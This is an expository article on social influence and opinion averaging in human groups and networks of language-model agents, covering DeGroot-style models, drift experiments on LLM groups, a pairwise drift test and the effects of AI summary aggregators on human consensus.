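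With log-normal guesses, more than half the people guess below the mean, so a random hub usually pulls the group's estimate down. This helps when the mean is too high, which happens if people overestimate or if their guesses are widely spread. It hurts when people underestimate and the spread is small, because the mean is already too low. In the example of nine people, giving the hub an extra third of the influence improves the group's estimate for eight of the nine possible hubs.

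But the ninth hub is so inaccurate that the gamble is a poor one by root-mean-square error, which is 131 if the group chooses its hub at random and 90 if it uses the plain mean. In their preprint, Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of being closer to the truth differs from mean squared error as a measure. A group may prefer the hub if it can tolerate an occasional very large error, but otherwise it should keep influence equal. In this example, the median or the geometric mean would be a better choice in either case.

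To test their theory, Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks, including those of Lorenz, Gürçay and Becker and their colleagues. For each task, they checked whether a normal or a log-normal distribution fitted the first answers better. They judged groups by the absolute error of the ordinary mean. The group's final error was lower with centralised influence when the log-normal distribution fitted better, as it did for most tasks, and lower with decentralised influence when the normal distribution fitted better.

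The analysis assumes that any exchange makes influence less equal, because some people are more persuasive or more stubborn than others even when everyone has the same links. This is plausible, but it treats unequal influence as chance, whereas in Becker's decentralised networks accurate people tended to gain influence. The two explanations are compatible, because a group's mean can improve either when good guessers gain influence or when whoever gains it happens to have a less extreme guess than the mean.

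Almaatouq and colleagues' test of the distribution of first answers does not require knowing the true answer, but someone has to see them all. A group without an aggregator cannot run the test for each new question. It may be able to rely on experience with similar questions, which tend to produce similarly shaped distributions.

The strength of influence matters as well as its distribution. In *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) simulated 100 agents, each pulled towards both the group's mean and its own first estimate, much like partly stubborn agents. They measured accuracy using the logarithms of the estimates, as Lorenz and colleagues did. One starting population had a geometric mean about 10 per cent below the truth and an ordinary mean about 30 per cent above it. As the agents move towards the ordinary mean, their geometric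 mean rises. A weak pull towards the group can therefore bring the geometric mean almost exactly to the truth, while full agreement leaves everyone 30 per cent too high.

In another population the geometric mean starts above the truth, so any pull towards the ordinary mean makes it worse. Mavrodiev and colleagues conclude that predicting whether social influence helps or harms requires knowing the group's starting diversity and error. Their mechanism also explains why the group's error fell slightly in the Zurich experiment when students saw the mean, which drew low answers upwards.

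### Talking, and questions that mislead

Most of these experiments let people exchange only numbers. Free discussion lets them explain their answers, but it also gives more influence to those who talk most, so Almaatouq and colleagues treat it as a centralised network. The evidence Becker reviews is mixed. Gustafson and co-authors (1973) found that discussion improved estimates and written feedback did not, while several later experiments found that written feedback helped. Navajas and co-authors (2018) found that small groups that discussed a question produced better estimates than large groups who answered alone.

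In any format, people's resistance to revising their answers helps the group only if those who resist are right. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory tests of a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see information about other answers and revise. In this study, a tricky question is one that people are likely to answer confidently but wrongly. Asking for the capital of Australia is tricky because many people are sure it is Sydney, whereas asking for the length of the Swiss–Italian border is difficult but not tricky, since few people would be sure of their answer.

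The groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, and more on the type of question than on who took part. Becker's review describes a similar risk with yes-or-no questions, where confidence seems to go with accuracy only if the majority is already right. When the majority is wrong, an exchange may enlarge it, because the people most reluctant to change their minds are the ones who are mistaken.

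Most of the learning in the Delphi experiment came from participants who were willing to say they were undecided. An organiser can make this easier by accepting "I don't know" as a first answer, so that people with no information don't have to invent a number for others to average. This doesn't help with confident mistakes. To find those, as with a bias shared by all the gauges, the organiser needs questions of the same kind with known answers.

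## Groups of language models, and AI summaries fed back to a group

A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no built-in averaging rule. An operator who connects several copies can instruct each one to give its neighbours certain weights, but the copies answer in text, and the opinion in an answer may not be the weighted average. As with people, only experiments can show whether DeGroot's model predicts how such a group behaves. The experiments so far suggest that it can predict how fast the group reaches agreement, but often not which opinion the group agrees on.

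### The right speed and the wrong destination

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran discussions among 20 agents, all using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on contested topics such as Bitcoin, euthanasia and remote work. Each agent began for, neutral or against. In each of 80 rounds, it read its neighbours' latest statements and rewrote its own. The researchers instructed some agents to give their own previous opinion 80 per cent of the weight and others to give it 60 per cent, and to divide the rest equally among their neighbours. A separate language model scored every statement on a scale that, after rescaling, runs from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

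The agents usually came close to agreement. Their final scores had an average standard deviation of 0.083, or 0.165 when the instructions left out the self-weights. In 110 experiments on networks with different second eigenvalues, the time disagreement took to halve closely followed the theoretical time.

The agents' final scores did not match the consensus DeGroot's model predicts, which is the influence-weighted mean of their starting scores. Yazici and colleagues found that the prediction differed from the final scores by 0.32 (root mean square). When they sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

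The topic mattered more than the starting opinions. In 150 further experiments, groups started with a large majority on one side. Groups that began against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favour could switch. On veganism, the pattern was reversed.

The two results fit together if all the agents feel the same small pull towards an opinion that the model already favours. Suppose each agent gives a share κ of its weight to a fixed opinion b:

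xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − κ)[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + κb

Because b is the same for everyone, it cancels out of the differences between agents. Disagreement shrinks by a factor of about (1 − κ)λ per round instead of λ, which is a small change when κ is small. But the influence-weighted mean, which should stay constant, now moves a fraction κ of the way to b each round, as if every agent gave that share of their weight to an invisible stubborn agent who always holds b. With λ = 0.8 and κ = 0.05, the halving time of disagreement falls only from 3.1 rounds to 2.5, yet after 80 rounds less than 2 per cent of the mean's original distance from b remains. If b = 0.3, a group whose mean starts at 0.8 ends at 0.31.

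Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found evidence of such a pull in three other families of models: Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They simulated discussions on contested topics and tested which mechanisms best explained how opinions changed. Adding a pull towards an opinion that depended on the model and the topic reduced the error in the estimated mean opinion by up to 88 per cent. The pattern was similar across model families, topics and networks.

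The pull may also differ between agents. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents in a one-way ring diagnose diseases from symptoms over five rounds. In one run, the probability the agents gave to the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93. No averaging rule can produce this, because 0.93 was higher than any agent's starting probability. Pokharel and Dantu therefore modeled each agent as having its own hidden anchor, a fixed opinion that pulls on it in every round, and tested whether anchors estimated from some runs could predict the changes in another.

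| Model | Runs that left the starting range by more than 0.10 | Variation in the changes explained by plain averaging | Explained with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 5% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 13% | Less than nothing |

"Less than nothing" means that the predictions were worse than predicting the average change every time. Anchors clearly improved the predictions only for Llama. Plain averaging did better for gpt-oss, but it still explained only 13 per cent of the variation, so it predicted the agents' next moves poorly. The anchors also did not reliably pull the agents towards the right diagnosis. Llama's groups made the right diagnosis in 43 per cent of runs, compared with 57 per cent for each of the other two models.

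### Measuring one exchange at a time

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how a model responds to a single message. It tested eight open models, small by current standards at 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on 45 claims, of which 15 are true, 15 are popular myths and 15 are uncertain. In each test, the model appears to have already stated its confidence that a claim is true. It then reads another participant's estimate and gives an updated one. The tests combined seven starting confidence levels, seven messages and four ways of wording them, for a total of 73,080 exchanges, including controls with no message.

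In 22 to 68 per cent of exchanges, depending on the model, the new estimate was outside the range between the two old ones. These figures overstate the effect of the messages, because models often change their answers when merely asked to reconsider. Measured against this spontaneous change, 4 to 38 per cent of updates left the range. In 5 to 24 per cent of exchanges where the two estimates were at least 30 percentage points apart, the update moved away from the other participant's estimate, which no set of non-negative weights can reproduce.

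Dhayalkar found that DeGroot's rule predicted single updates reasonably well but could still get the group's direction wrong, because the rule keeps the mean near its starting value while the actual mean drifts. Small errors in the same direction build up over many rounds, as they do when agents consistently hear their neighbours' estimates as higher than they are.

### Real groups of 12 and simulated groups of 10,000

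Dhayalkar tested the consequences in two ways, which carry different weight as evidence. In the first, groups of 12 real copies of a model exchanged estimates for eight rounds on four kinds of network, with 80 groups for each model. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates grew in 6 to 26 per cent of rounds, whereas under averaging it never grows. Changing the network moved a group's final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. On the two myths tested, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, groups of Gemma-3-4B finished at 79 per cent confidence and groups of Llama-3.1-8B at 14 per cent.

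The second test used simulated agents instead of live language models. Dhayalkar turned each model's measured responses into a formula and simulated 10,000 agents that followed it for 30 rounds. For four of the eight models, the simulated populations came to hold the false claims with confidence, whatever the network: Gemma-3-4B and the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The simulated population for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected the claims, so size alone did not decide the outcome. These results are projections that depend on the formula staying accurate over many rounds, but the real groups of Gemma-3-4B and the largest Qwen model did end on the same side as the simulations.

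In the simulations, the network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final mean. DeGroot's model could produce the same result, because it uses connectivity to predict how fast a group agrees, not where it ends. In a large network without dominant agents, averaging would end near the starting mean however the links were arranged. The stronger evidence against averaging is that the starting mean often had little effect. For three of the language models, groups that started at 30 and 70 per cent confidence ended at almost the same level.

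Dhayalkar's results are compatible with those of Yazici and colleagues, who measured both the speed of convergence and its end point and found that only the speed matched the theory. Dhayalkar tested the end point and also found that it did not match.

The wording of messages also affected the result. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the final mean was 30 per cent when agents stated their estimates with certainty and 61 per cent when they called them guesses. The networks, the starting values and the rule for the numbers in the messages were the same in both cases. An operator who changes only the message template may therefore change the group's answer.

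### Why the Friedkin–Johnsen model can fit

Several other studies report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which agents keep some weight on their starting opinions, describes groups of language models well. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, had five agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, each hearing all the others. They used GPT-5.4 Mini and two Qwen2.5 models. The fitted opinions were close to the agents' actual opinions, with a mean squared error of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found good fits over ten rounds for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, and a looser fit for Mistral-3-14B. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 followed the model most closely and Mistral Large least closely.

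A good fit is weaker evidence for a model than a good prediction. Bause and colleagues estimated new weights for every question after seeing the discussion. With five agents, their model has 25 adjustable numbers: a stubbornness and a self-weight for each agent, and 15 weights between agents. Yazici and colleagues fixed the weights in advance and used them to predict where the group would end, which is a much harder test. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* comes closer to prediction by fitting the early rounds and forecasting the later ones. The forecasts captured much of what followed, though the agents' behaviour changed somewhat over time.

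The Friedkin–Johnsen model can't reproduce estimates that move outside the starting range, but it can fit them closely if they are only slightly outside it. In Pokharel and Dantu's experiment, the average excursion was 0.22 for Llama but only 0.07 or 0.08 for the other two language models.

In Bause and colleagues' study, the weights changed from question to question mainly because confident agents gained influence, especially those more confident than everyone else in the group. This can help when the most confident agent is right. Suppose one of five agents gives 90 per cent probability to the right answer and 5 per cent to each of two wrong ones, while the other four give 30 per cent to the right answer and 60 per cent to the same wrong one. The plain average favours the wrong answer by 49 per cent to 42, but a group that follows its most confident member chooses the right one. If the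 confident agent is mistaken, following it makes the group less accurate. Bause and colleagues found that competent agents tended to gain influence, but they warn that confidence need not reflect competence. Likewise, the influence of people who resisted changing their answers helped only when those people were more competent.

### Tests on newer models

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how more capable models change opinions when passing them on. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-4-Scout, GPT-5.4 and the smaller version of GPT-5.4. Both GPT models exaggerated opinions in either direction, Llama shifted them all downwards, and Claude amplified negative opinions more than positive ones. In groups that followed DeGroot's rule, lopsided distortions built up over the rounds and produced a confident but wrong consensus, whereas averaging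 without distortion would have ended at 0.50.

Groups whose agents stayed attached to their starting opinions moved much less. To see why, suppose every exchange adds 0.02 to the opinions agents hear. With DeGroot averaging and no self-weight, the group's mean rises by 0.4 in 20 rounds. If the agents instead give half their weight to their own starting opinions, the rise never exceeds 0.02, because each round also removes half of the error carried over from the last. However, the agents then no longer fully agree.

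Later models had also surpassed these newer ones by the end of 2026. The size and direction of the distortion differ even between models of the same generation, so an operator should measure both on the model that the group will use.

### A pairwise test for drift

Dhayalkar's method gives operators a cheap way to do this before they connect any agents:

1. Choose claims with known answers that resemble the questions the group will discuss. Include false claims that many people believe.
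2. Set up a conversation in which the model appears to have stated a confidence of x per cent in a claim.
3. Show it another participant's estimate of y per cent, worded as the group's messages will be, and ask for its updated confidence.
4. Repeat the exchange with x and y swapped.
5. Subtract the mean of the two old estimates from the mean of the two new ones. The result is the drift.
6. Cover the range from low to high values of x and y, and average the drift separately for true and false claims.
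7. As a control, ask the model to reconsider without showing it another estimate.

For example, suppose a model estimates 35 per cent, is shown an estimate of 65 per cent, and changes its answer to 52 per cent. When the same model starts at 65 per cent and is shown 35 per cent, it changes its answer to 66 per cent, moving away from the other estimate. The mean rises from 50 to 59 per cent, a drift of 9 percentage points. If the model averaged with constant weights, the two changes would cancel.

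Dhayalkar calculated the updated confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible two-digit answer. These probabilities are not fully available for many commercial models, but an operator can ask the model the same question several times and average the answers.

The two smallest models in the table drift upward by the same amount on true and false claims, which means they are agreeing with claims in general rather than weighing evidence.

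| Model | Drift on true claims (percentage points) | Drift on false claims | Simulated groups accept false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +22.9 | +24.8 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | +9.6 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.3 | −7.0 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.9 | −2.5 | Yes, in 83% of runs |
| Gemma-3-4B | +10.2 | −1.5 | Yes, in 88% of runs |
| Gemma-2-9B | +10.7 | −4.0 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +18.7 | −8.8 | No |
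| Mistral-7B | +5.0 | −8.4 | No |

Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B would pass a simple test for upward drift on false claims, yet their groups accepted such claims. One likely reason is that the table averages over 15 false claims and all combinations of estimates, while the groups discussed only two of those claims. The average also includes widely separated pairs of estimates, which become less common as a group approaches agreement. An average drift near zero therefore doesn't rule out upward drift in a group. The operator should look at the drift for each claim, particularly when x and y are close, and then run a small real group twice, once from a low starting mean and once from a high one. If both runs reach the same estimate, it comes from the model rather than the agents' starting estimates.

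### An AI summary inside a human group

An AI system can also affect averaging among people. They read its summaries, their opinions shift, and what they write next becomes part of the data for its next version. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* adds such a system to DeGroot's model. The paper assumes that people average exactly as the model requires, and it reports no experiments.

The AI aggregator, as the paper calls it, takes a weighted mean of the current estimates:

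m(t) = α₁x₁(t) + α₂x₂(t) + … + αₙxₙ(t)

The training weights αᵢ sum to one. A person who writes more online, for example, may have a larger one. The aggregator's output a(t) then moves towards this mean:

a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t)

Here ρ lies between zero and one and measures persistence, so a low ρ means fast updating. Each person gives the output a weight of βᵢ and averages with their neighbours as before:

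xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ)[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + βᵢa(t)

The aggregator has no information of its own. Its first output, a(1), is the weighted mean of the starting estimates, m(0), and people start using it in the next round.

In this system the aggregator is simply one more agent, so the equation s = sW gives its influence:

influence of the aggregator = (β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₙsₙ) / (1 − ρ)

If everyone gives the summary 20 per cent of their weight, the aggregator has twice as much influence as all the people combined when ρ is 0.9, and 20 times as much when ρ is 0.99. At the higher value, almost the whole consensus comes from the aggregator's first output, which used the original estimates before anyone had counted the same information twice. A fast aggregator has less influence and keeps taking in opinions that the network and its own earlier summaries have already distorted.

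### The speed threshold

Suppose a population consists of a majority group and a minority group half as large, and links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups. All the starting estimates are equally good, so the majority should have 66.7 per cent of the influence. Without an aggregator it has 75.9 per cent, because its members mostly hear one another. An aggregator therefore improves the result if it makes the majority's share fall between 57.5 and 75.9 per cent.

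The next table shows the majority's final share of influence under two patterns of use. In each, members of one group give the summary 90 per cent of their weight and members of the other give it 10 per cent.

| Training weight on the majority | Updating | Majority relies on the summary | Minority relies on the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 63%, better | 78%, worse |
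| One half | Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 52%, worse | 71%, better |
| Two thirds | Slow (ρ = 0.99) | 67%, better | 67%, better |
| One half | Slow (ρ = 0.99) | 50%, worse | 51%, worse |

With fast updating, even training weights that match the groups' sizes can do harm. When the minority relies on the summary, its members replace their own group's opinions with a mixture that is mostly the majority's, while the majority's members keep listening to each other. Reducing the majority's training weight to one half fixes this case but makes the other worse. A weight of 0.6 would help slightly in both cases, but designers rarely know how segregated a population is or who will use their system, so the weights have to work in many more cases than these two.

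The paper's main theorem addresses this problem for groups of fixed relative size. It concerns training weights that beat having no aggregator for every level of segregation in a given range and every pattern of use. A range of such weights exists when ρ is above a threshold, but not when ρ is below it and updating is fast. The threshold depends on the groups' sizes and on the range of segregation, which the proof assumes to be wide. If segregation is measured as the ratio of link probabilities within groups to those between groups, and the majority is twice as large as the minority, the range has to start above 4 and extend beyond 40.

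Slow updating does not correct for bad training weights, as the last row of the table shows, because it preserves the first summary, good or bad. People in the model also receive no new information after the start. If the true value changed, a slow aggregator would keep repeating an old answer, as running consensus does after the water level changes.

The paper also considers the case where both groups rely on the aggregator equally. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and has more than 80 per cent of the training weight, the aggregator always makes the consensus worse, and more segregation increases the error. Giving the minority more than half the weight has less predictable effects. When the groups use the summary lightly, this weighting helps at moderate levels of segregation, but it overcorrects when segregation is low and does harm again when segregation is high.

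### One global aggregator or several local ones

In an extension with two topics, each group has first-hand information about only one. Its members start with an estimate of zero on the other topic, and this estimate is averaged in like any other. Ideally, only the informed group would influence the result on each topic. A local aggregator trains only on the informed group's opinions about its topic, and that group relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. A global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics.

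For the same two groups, suppose ρ is one half. Informed people give their local aggregator half their weight and the others give it a tenth. In the global case, everyone gives the aggregator 30 per cent of their weight, and its training weights match the groups' sizes. The informed group's influence is then:

| Topic | No aggregator | One global aggregator | Two local aggregators |
|---|---|---|---|
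| The majority's | 76% | 71% | 92% |
| The minority's | 24% | 29% | 66% |

The paper proves that local aggregators always do better than no aggregator on both topics, and that a global aggregator always does worse than local ones on at least one topic. The second result follows from the first. A global aggregator gives each group the same influence on both topics, so the two percentages in its column must add up to 100, as they do without an aggregator. Local aggregators raise both percentages above the no-aggregator level, so theirs add up to more than 100, and at least one must be higher than the global aggregator's percentage for the same topic.

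Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. They specify whose opinions each local aggregator uses, and a global system with the same information could use different training weights for each topic. The error that the local aggregators reduce also arises only because uninformed people contribute zeros. If these people stayed silent until they heard an estimate, as in Banerjee and colleagues' model, the informed group would have all the influence on its topic without any aggregator.
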